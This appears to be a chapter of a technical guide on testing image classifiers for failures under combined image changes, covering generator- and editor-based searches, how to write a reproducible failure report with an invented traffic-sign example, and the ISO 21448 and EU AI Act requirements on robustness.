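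Testers who record how they altered each image should start from that record when grouping failures, instead of trying to recover the transformations from the images. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers with a planted weakness for images taken from the side. When they clustered the results using the images alone, 62% of the ten images that best fitted the relevant group had been taken from the side, compared with 91% when they used only the recorded details of each scan, which include the viewing direction. Recorded details did much worse, at 36%, when the weakness came from wrong labels in the training data.

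The same combination may harm some kinds of image much more than others, as Otte and colleagues found with night scenes and yellow fields. A tester can allow for this by adding image properties, such as the type of sign or the brightness of the original photograph, to the decision tree alongside the severity levels. If the tree then splits the rotated and darkened signs by type, the rule might become "rotated by more than 20 degrees, darkened to less than half, and showing a number". Each added property makes the tree more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance, so the longer rule needs to be confirmed separately on enough new photographs of signs that show a number.

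## Do the failures carry over to realistic changes of scene?

A tester can control rotation and brightness exactly, but photographs differ in many other ways. A minivan may be in a snowy forest or on a beach, orange or black, and facing toward or away from the camera. No simple pixel formula turns one of these photographs into another. Image generators can produce such scenes from text, and image editors can change the background, weather or material in an existing photograph.

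The search for harmful combinations works much as before, with values such as "snowy" or "orange" in place of severity levels. But the tester has less control, because adding "snowy" to a generator's prompt may also change the type of car. The generator also produces a new image for every description, so the tester can't compare clean, single-change and combined versions of the same image to count joint-only failures. The tester has to compare error rates between groups of images instead.

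### Searching through descriptions

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, presented an early method of this kind, called PromptAttack. They used it to look for minivans that ImageNet classifiers mistake for other vehicles:

1. List the attributes and their values. Four viewpoints, four sizes, 13 colours, six kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds give 18,720 combinations.
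2. Choose a three-way covering array. Theirs had 1,230 combinations, close to the minimum of 15 × 13 × 6 = 1,170.
3. Turn each combination into a description, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", and generate 16 images from it with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator.
4. Run the classifier and rank the combinations by the median probability it gives to a wrong label, such as "snowplow". The median limits the influence of a few badly drawn images.

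Metzen told ICCV Daily (2023), a conference magazine, that other studies often only show examples of errors, which doesn't establish how reliably a method finds them. So the researchers also built 20 classifiers, each with a planted weakness on one of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type. With at least 16 images per combination, the search ranked the combination with the planted weakness close to first.

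The ImageNet classifier ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 images of a small orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest as "snowplow". Changing only one of these attributes at a time did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the combination does because snowplows are more often orange, and more often in front of snowy forests, than minivans are, and because the view from behind hides the minivan's lack of a plow.

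The table shows the description that raised the "snowplow" probability most for each classifier.

| Classifier | Worst description found | Median probability of "snowplow" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.32 |
| ViT-L/32 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.28 |
| ResNet50 | centre view, large, black, snowy street | 0.19 |
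| ConvNeXt-B | front view, huge, purple, snowy field | 0.13 |

All five descriptions include snow, but only three of the classifiers share the full combination. VGG16 labelled 25% of the images of the orange minivan "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. This is indirect evidence that most of the images showed minivans.

Metzen and colleagues also searched automatically for real photographs that matched the description, then selected 16 by hand. The classifiers called between six and eight of them snowplows, so the failure isn't confined to generated images. Even ConvNeXt-B got six wrong, far more than its 1% on generated images would suggest. But with only 16 photographs, six errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The researchers also had no comparison photographs, such as orange minivans without snow, so the check doesn't show that the failure in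 real photographs also depends on the combination.

### Choosing which images to generate

Generating the images takes far longer than classifying them. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) needed about 12 minutes on one graphics processor to produce 50 usable images for one combination. They discarded any image that CLIP matched better to another combination's description, so they sometimes had to generate hundreds to keep 50.

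The researchers tested a ViT-B/16 that is over 99% accurate at deciding whether an ordinary ImageNet photograph contains a dog. Weather, location, time of day, colour and viewpoint gave 1,032 possible combinations. The researchers generated images for all of them, which took about 200 hours, so they could compare search methods against the full results.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide what to test next. In this study, the search begins by testing 10 random combinations and fitting a simple model that predicts accuracy from the attributes. It then tests the combination that is most likely to have low accuracy according to the model, adds the result to the data, refits the model and repeats.

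The search found all 103 of the worst combinations (the lowest 10%) after testing about 300, according to one passage of the paper, or about 40% of the 1,032, according to another. A genetic algorithm was somewhat slower. Covering arrays were little better than random choice, which is not surprising, since they spread tests evenly and ignore the results. (The array that the study calls three-way had only 61 combinations. Eight colours, six outdoor locations and four kinds of weather already make 192 triples, so it can't have covered them all.)

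Le Coz and colleagues chose a form of linear regression as their predictive model. It adds up a separate effect for each attribute and has no term for interactions. Random forests, which can represent interactions, ranked the combinations about equally well, so most of this classifier's failures seem to come from attributes whose effects add up, such as an odd colour plus darkness. A linear model could easily miss a failure like the orange minivan's if each attribute alone had almost no effect. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete search may overlook a combination that is difficult for different reasons from the rest.

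### When the generator changes something else

*Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a failure mode that was named after the wrong cause. An ImageNet classifier got only 2% of images right when Stable Diffusion generated them from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", so the grass background seemed to be causing the errors.

But the generated plates were nearly all empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually hold food. The researchers then used ImageNet photographs to teach the generator what each class normally looks like. With this version, accuracy fell only from 90% to 75% when they put the plates on grass, but to 6% when they asked for empty plates. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, and confirmed that the missing food was the main problem.

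The studies of minivans and dogs have similar flaws. Metzen and colleagues note that the misclassified "rear views" are a mixture of rear and side views. Le Coz and colleagues found that nearly all their pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, but the pictures with snow instead of rain did not. A tester who read only the attributes might blame the rain for errors that the drawing style caused. Testers should look at the images and note what else they have in common before naming a failure mode after its description.

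### Combining edits to a photograph

An editor starts from a real photograph, which makes it easier to keep the object the same. Adversarial Scenario Attack, which Song, Go and Jung (2026) introduced in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, searches for combinations of such edits:

1. A language model that accepts images receives the photograph, its label and the results so far. It proposes three edits: one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the object's material or colour.
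2. An image editor, FLUX.2, applies each edit to the original photograph.
3. The software scores each result by subtracting the classifier's score for the correct label from its highest score for any other label. A positive result means that the classifier is wrong.
4. A greedy step joins the best edit to the next best with the word "and", applies both, and keeps the combination only if the score rises. It then tries to add the remaining edit.
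5. If the classifier is wrong at any point, the language model checks whether the edited image is plausible and still shows the same object. If so, the search ends. Otherwise, it continues until it has queried the classifier 100 times.

Suppose a new background scores −0.3, fog −0.4 and a new material −0.6. If the background and fog together score −0.1, the search keeps both. If adding the material then lowers the score to −0.2, the search drops the material. Because the search follows scores and not just labels, it can combine edits that are harmless separately. But it can miss a pair of edits that works only together if neither edit alone improves the best combination so far.

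Song and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 photographs and eight ImageNet classifiers. It succeeded on 78% to 98% of the photographs, depending on the classifier, and successful searches took only 6 to 14 queries on average. The lowest success rate was on MambaVision, where the best of four earlier methods reached 21%. However, the method finds the worst case for each image rather than failure modes.

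### Reusing the edits on other images

A second experiment comes closer to testing for failure modes. Song and colleagues applied the edits found for particular photographs, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs of the same 430 classes. The table gives the error rate on these images, averaged over 11 classifiers.

| Classifier used to find the edits | Full method | Without the combining step | Without combining, fixed types of edit or feedback |
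|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | 43.4 | 35.3 | 31.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 43.8 | 37.4 | 31.3 |
| Vision Mamba | 41.8 | 35.5 | 26.7 |

These percentages count every misclassified edited image, including those that the classifiers already get wrong without any edit. The edits therefore caused fewer errors than the table suggests, though probably still many. Song and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unedited images, but the ordinary ResNet-50 that Hsiung and colleagues tested got about 24% of clean ImageNet images wrong. With the edits found on Swin, ResNet-50 got 49.5% wrong. If its error rate on the unedited images is similar to 24%, at most 24 of the 49.5 points are old errors, and the edits caused new errors on at least 25% of the images.

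The calculation also makes the figures too low by counting all 50 images of a class as correct when the search found no edit for that class. This complicates the comparison between columns. Combining edits raised the error rate by 6 to 8 points, but it also helped the search succeed more often. Some of the increase may therefore come from fewer classes being counted as error-free, rather than from more harmful edits. The study doesn't apply the parts of each combined edit separately to the same 21,500 images, so we can't tell how many failures need the combination.

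The averages also combine results from a different edit for each class. An edit that makes the classifier mislabel 45 of 50 photographs of one class would be a strong candidate for a failure mode, while one that leads to 10 errors in 50 might have added nothing to the usual errors. Results for each class would show which edits had which effect.

Edits found on one classifier caused about as many errors in the others. Swin's error rate was 36.7% with edits found on Swin itself, 36.9% with those found on ConvNeXt and 34.9% with those found on Vision Mamba. Either the classifiers share many weaknesses, or some of the edits damage the images in ways that would cause errors in any classifier.

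Human judges could help decide between these explanations, but in this study the language model that proposed the edits also judged whether the object had survived. The reuse experiment counts every misclassified image, whether or not the edit preserved the object. Riccio and Tonella's results with house numbers show how misleading such a count can be. Fidelity scores such as SSIM don't help much, because a new background is supposed to change most of the pixels.

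In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) studies automatic edits for training classifiers and recommends that people check a random sample of the edits the software accepts. The same check works for testing. Suppose a classifier gets 40% of edited images wrong, and the sample shows that 5% of the edits changed the object. Even if all of those were counted as errors, the error rate on the remaining images would still be 35/95, or 37%. If 25% of the edits had changed the object, the error rate on the rest could be as low as 15/75, or 20%.

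Any large edit can shift a classifier's scores, so Alavi also compares each edit with a placebo of the same kind, such as replacing one ordinary background with another. A simpler control is to run the editor without asking for a change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this control with another editor, for models that answer questions about images, and marks where the output differs from the original. If a classifier makes nearly as many errors after either control as after "add snow", the snow is probably not causing the errors.

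### What goes wrong in ordinary photographs

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, started from real photographs instead. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three typical photographs of the same class, and marked which of 16 factors made it different. The factors included pose, background, lighting, colour, texture and whether something hid part of the object. For each factor, the researchers calculated

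error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy misclassified about a third of images with unusual texture, partly hidden objects or unusual subtypes of a class, which is 2.0 to 2.1 times its overall error rate of 16%. Across 2,200 models, the same kinds of image were the hardest to classify, whatever the architecture, training method or amount of training data.

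This supports the idea that classifiers share weaknesses, but part of the agreement may come from the test. The factors with the most errors are also the ones where ImageNet's labels are most often wrong, and a model that correctly identifies a mislabelled object is counted as mistaken. Also, only one person annotated each image.

Differences in background caused relatively few errors in ImageNet-X, which seems to conflict with the studies that used generators and editors. But annotators marked the background as different in 71% of the images, so most of these backgrounds were quite ordinary and much less rare than a snowy forest behind a minivan.

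The main analysis assigns one factor to each image, so it doesn't measure combinations. The annotators did mark every factor they noticed, but rare combinations leave little to analyse. They marked 515 images as darker than usual and 2,866 as showing a smaller object. If these factors were independent, only about 30 images would have both, spread over 1,000 classes. Generators can supply hundreds of images of such a combination.

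In ImageNet-X, as in Sarkar's experiments, fixing one weakness seemed to make another worse. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with random colour changes of increasing strength. The networks became more robust to unusual colour and brightness, but less robust to unusual poses. This doesn't necessarily mean they made more errors on unusual poses, because the error ratio is relative to the overall error rate. If the overall rate fell from 25% to 22% while the rate for unusual poses stayed at 20%, the ratio for pose would rise from 0.80 to 0.91. A tester who retrains a classifier on colour changes should therefore measure its accuracy on unusual poses directly, with and without a colour change.

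### Checking a failure with a camera

Failures on artificial images can match failures on real ones quite well. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) used computer graphics to place objects in different positions and scenes. They found, for example, that a classifier usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in front of one mountain landscape. To test whether such results hold in reality, they built a computer model of an actual room and chose ten rendered scenes for each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then arranged the real objects in the same way and photographed them.

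The classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both in 85% of cases. Because it failed on half the renderings, the two results would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, perhaps because their surfaces are hard to render.

A classifier can do well on generated images and still fail on real ones. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used 32,200 generated counterparts of ImageNet photographs to study classifiers trained on artificial images. They deliberately built a classifier with an error rate of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. But among normally trained classifiers, those that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more on real ones. The error rate on generated images is therefore a reasonable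 guide to where to look for failures, but a poor estimate of the error rate on photographs.

To show that the minivan failure occurs in photographs and depends on the combination of attributes, a tester would need photographs of orange minivans from behind in snow, and three comparison groups that each change one attribute: another colour, no snow, or a front view. The tester should choose the photographs without seeing the classifier's answers, and other people should confirm that each shows a minivan. Suppose the classifier gets 35% of the first group wrong and less than 5% of each of the others. With 100 photographs per group, the margin of error on the 35% is about 9 points either way, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance, and all three attributes matter. If the classifier gets hardly any of the first group wrong, the original failure probably came from the generator.

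If photographs of a rare combination are hard to find, the tester can stage them, as Leclerc and colleagues did. Photographing the same cars from both sides, with and without snow, also lets the tester count joint-only failures car by car for those two attributes.

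## What should a report of a failure mode contain?

The person who finds a failure mode is often not the one who has to deal with it. A developer may have to retrain the classifier, a customer may have to decide where not to use it, and a second tester may want to reproduce the finding. All three need to know exactly which images cause the errors and how strong the evidence is.

Here is an invented report that would help none of them:

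> SignReader is not robust to rotated traffic signs in poor light. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 67%.

The next report, also invented, describes the same failure in full.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | SignReader 2.3 misreads 120 of 400 new photographs of traffic signs (30%, 95% interval 25.5–34.5%) after a 20° clockwise rotation and a darkening to 0.4 times the original brightness. |
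| Model | SignReader 2.3, weights file of 3 November 2026 (checksum attached), 16-bit arithmetic, 20 classes |
| Preprocessing | Resize to 224 × 224 pixels, apply the transformations, then divide pixel values by 255. No automatic brightness correction. |
| First step: rotation | 20° clockwise around the centre, OpenCV 4.10, bilinear interpolation, black corners, same frame size |
| Second step: darkening | Multiply every pixel value by 0.4 and round to the nearest whole number |
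| Search | All 216 combinations of rotation (0° to 20° in steps of 4°), brightness factor (1 to 0.4 in steps of 0.12) and Gaussian blur (standard deviation 0 to 2.5 pixels in steps of 0.5), on 500 photographs. This configuration had the lowest accuracy of the 36 without blur, 67%. |
| Nearby settings, same 500 photographs | 16° and 0.4: 74%. 20° and 0.52: 77%. 12° and 0.64: 91%. |
| New test set | 400 photographs of 400 different signs, 20 per class, with no overlap with the training or search photographs |
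| Correct answers on the new set | Clean 388 (97%), rotation only 372 (93%), darkening only 376 (94%), both 280 (70%) |
| Joint-only failures | 86 (21.5%, 95% interval 17.5–25.5%) |
| Classes affected | Five speed-limit classes: 66 errors in 100 photographs (3 when clean). Stop signs: 13 in 20. The other 14 classes: 41 in 280. |
| Wrong labels | In 58 of the 66 speed-limit errors, the output is another speed limit. The most common is 80 for 30 (16 of 20 photographs). |
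| Check by people | Three people who had not seen the originals labelled the 120 misread images, mixed with 40 clean ones. The majority was right on 111 of the 120 and on all 40 clean ones. |
| Not tested | Anticlockwise rotation, photographs taken at night, other versions of SignReader |

### Making the same images again

In the short report, "rotated" could mean by 5 degrees or by 90, and "poor light" could mean a low brightness factor or photographs taken at dusk. Even "20 degrees" is ambiguous, because a positive angle turns the picture anticlockwise in OpenCV but clockwise in some other software.

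A 20-degree rotation also leaves about 12% of a square frame empty, and the full report specifies that these empty corners are black. If the black corners contribute to the errors, a tester who instead fills them by reflecting the picture at its edge will find fewer errors, and will need to know about this difference to understand why.

Interpolation estimates pixel values at positions between pixels. Suppose the edge of a dark line on a sign falls between pixels with values 200 and 50, and the software is estimating the value 40% of the way from the first to the second. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closer pixel and gives 200. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average, 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140, which softens the edge. A bilinear rotation therefore adds a little blur, and a classifier that is sensitive to blur may do worse with it.

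Preprocessing can change the result even more. If SignReader's software automatically stretched the brightness range of each photograph, it would undo most of the darkening. The position of the resizing step matters especially for blur, because a 2-pixel blur almost disappears when a photograph shrinks from 2,000 pixels wide to 224.

The model entry includes the number format because the same weights can give slightly different scores in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists reduced numerical precision among the possible causes of problems in production. Its robustness guide recommends identical environments for validation and production, and gives an example of a company that stores its experiments with the matching version of the model.

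### Showing that the combination is responsible

The short report gives one accuracy, 67%, and nothing to compare it with. The classifier might get only 70% of clean photographs right, or it might fail on dark photographs whether or not they are rotated. The full report rules out both by including the accuracies on clean, rotated and darkened photographs. If the two transformations affected accuracy independently, accuracy under the combination would be 0.93 × 0.94 / 0.97, or about 90%, but the measured accuracy is 70%.

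Readers can also use the four totals to check the count of joint-only failures. SignReader made 64 errors in total on the clean, rotated and darkened photographs, so at least 56 of its 120 failures under the combination must be joint-only. The reported count of 86 meets this minimum, but a count of 40 would have been a mistake.

For the developer, the classes and wrong labels may be the most useful entries. The error rate is 66% for speed limits and about 15% for the 14 classes in the last group, so photographs of speed-limit signs are the obvious ones to add to the training data. The wrong labels also help the developer judge how much harm an error could do. Reading 30 as 80 might make a car speed up, but confusing two parking signs probably wouldn't. But 20 photographs per class are too few for precise rates. With 13 errors in 20, the true error rate for stop signs could be from about 43%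 to 82%.

The nearby settings show roughly where the classifier starts to fail. A customer whose cameras never tilt by more than 12 degrees can see that accuracy was still 91% at that angle with a brightness factor of 0.64. The report doesn't give the accuracy at 12 degrees with a brightness factor of 0.4, so a customer with darker photographs should ask for it.

### How far to trust the 30%

The interval for an error rate p measured on n photographs is approximately

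p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.30 and n = 400, the margin is 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. A second tester who runs the classifier on the same 400 photographs should get almost exactly the same answers. A tester who collects 400 new photographs could find an error rate anywhere from about 24% to 36% without contradicting the report. This range is wider than the margin because both measurements vary by chance.

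The formula assumes that the photographs are independent, which is why the report specifies 400 different signs. Ten video frames of each of 40 signs would also make 400 images, but if the classifier gets all ten frames right or all ten wrong for each sign, the 400 images provide only as much information as 40 photographs. The interval would then be about 16–44%.

In the short report, "worst case" could mean the single configuration that is worst for the whole set or a different worst configuration for each image. The short report also doesn't make clear that the 67% comes from the search photographs, where the lowest of many results tends to be low partly by chance. The full report gives the number of configurations tried and bases its main result on new photographs.

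The human check matters because nine of the misread images may be too damaged to count against the classifier. If those nine are left out of the failures, SignReader still fails on 111 of 400 photographs, or 28%.

A report that a classifier passed needs most of the same entries. If the tester ran only a small set of combinations, the report should also estimate how many inputs would pass that set but fail a fuller one, as M3-Test's residual-failure measure does.

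### How an average can hide a failure mode

Testers often summarise a large grid of configurations by its average accuracy. Suppose one classifier gets 90% of images right under each of 25 combinations of rotation and darkening. Another gets 92.5% right under 24 of them and 30% under the other one. Both average 90%, but the second has a severe failure mode. A report should therefore give the average accuracy, the lowest accuracy and the configuration that produced the lowest.

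Averaging over a smaller part of the grid makes such a failure easier to see. In *TestifAI*, Arif and colleagues let testers choose the part with a Boolean query, which joins conditions on severity levels with "and" or "or". One of their examples is

(zoom > 2) or (brightness = 5 and blur = 1)

With three transformations at six levels each, this selects 111 of the 216 configurations, 108 with zoom at level 3 or higher and three with less zoom. TestifAI returns the unweighted average accuracy over all 111. In the example of the two classifiers, a query for the single bad combination would return 30%.

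The query compactly states which conditions a result covers, but a report should also say how many of the accuracies are predictions rather than measurements. With TestifAI, 77 of the 111 accuracies here would be predictions.

Readers also can't interpret the levels without their settings. In the study's driving task, "contrast > 2" means multiplying pixel values by at least 2.1, and "scale = 5" means enlarging the picture sixfold. If a query limits predicted input fidelity, the report should state the limit and how the tester chose it.

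### Hypotheses and model cards

A tester can also state the expected result before running the test. *Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for testing such hypotheses. The tool divides each image into small square patches, then rotates, covers, blurs or shuffles some of them. In one template, the tester chooses p and q and predicts that q% of the images will keep their original label after a random p% of the patches are rotated. The tool then produces the altered images and reports the pass rate, the share that the classifier labels correctly.

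For SignReader, the hypothesis might have been that the classifier still classifies at least 90% of signs correctly after a 20-degree rotation and darkening to 0.4. The measured 70%, with an interval of 65.5–74.5%, clearly contradicts it. Setting the 90% threshold in advance keeps the tester from choosing one afterwards that makes the result look better or worse.

Rotating patches of a photograph, unlike rotating the whole photograph, leaves pieces that no longer fit together. Shuffling the patches can even destroy the object's shape, so a wrong answer may not indicate a flaw in the classifier. Du and colleagues mention combining operations, such as rotation followed by covering, but the results they discuss compare the operations separately.

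They also recommend drawing test images from the whole dataset, including the training images. This gives a search more chances to find errors. But accuracy on training images usually overestimates accuracy on new ones, so the final figures should come from photographs the classifier has never seen.

An experiment that tested classifiers on bird photographs with replaced backgrounds shows why a report should list results by group. Average accuracy was high, but when the results were grouped by type of bird and type of background, accuracy in the worst group was much lower. The classifiers were weak on particular pairings of bird and background, which can't be seen from the average.

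Du and colleagues suggest putting the checklist's results in the evaluation section of a model card, a document that describes a model's performance and intended uses. A card covers the whole model, so it has little room for the details of one failure, but it could include SignReader's one-sentence finding, the affected classes and a link to the full report. AESIA advises companies to update the card and notify users when a model no longer meets its documented level of robustness.

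### What the driving standard asks for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system misreading what is in front of it. Its central term is "triggering condition", which ISO (2022) defines as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to dangerous behaviour. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

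In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a combination can be a triggering condition. According to a note to the definition, there can be multiple conditions, which may develop gradually. Another note describes misuse that leads to dangerous behaviour only when further conditions are present. The definition doesn't mention combinations of image transformations or set a number of conditions to test together, but the standard's bibliography lists a NIST report on combinatorial testing. The second edition was still a working draft in July 2026.

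To make the SignReader report useful to a car's safety team, the tester would have to translate it into these terms. The triggering condition might be "a speed-limit sign that leans by about 20 degrees, seen at dusk", and the dangerous behaviour might be driving at 80 in a 30 zone. The tester would also need evidence for this translation, because a darkened daytime photograph differs from one taken at dusk.

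### What EU law asks for, and when

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their surroundings. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

The Act's documentation rules come closer to the full report above. Under the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, a provider must document:

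- its testing procedures, test data and measures of accuracy and robustness
- its test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the system's limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes

Neither Article 15 nor Annex IV mentions combined conditions. A provider could test rotation and darkness separately, file complete reports of both tests and never discover the failure in the example. But a provider that knew of the failure would find it hard to justify omitting it from the limitations.

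AESIA's non-binding guide to Article 15 illustrates robustness with a single change: a classifier that recognises a car should still recognise it after a 5-degree rotation. The guide also refers to prEN 18229-2, a European standard on accuracy and robustness that was a draft when AESIA revised the guide in December 2025.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them but left the wording of Article 15 and Annex IV unchanged.

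| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act itself lists, such as biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to systems on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

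Motor vehicles are an exception because they belong to a group of products, now including machinery, to which only a few articles of the Act apply directly. Article 15 is not one of them, so a traffic-sign classifier built into a car would not have to meet it directly, even after August 2028.

The July regulation also added a duty to pass on known failures. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the legal role of provider. The original provider must then inform it about "known limitations and failure modes" where this is relevant to meeting the Act's requirements, and give it technical access for testing. The duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out such a change. The wording doesn't mention or exclude combinations. It also doesn't specify how much detail to give about each failure, so an original provider might try to comply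 with something like the two sentences about SignReader.
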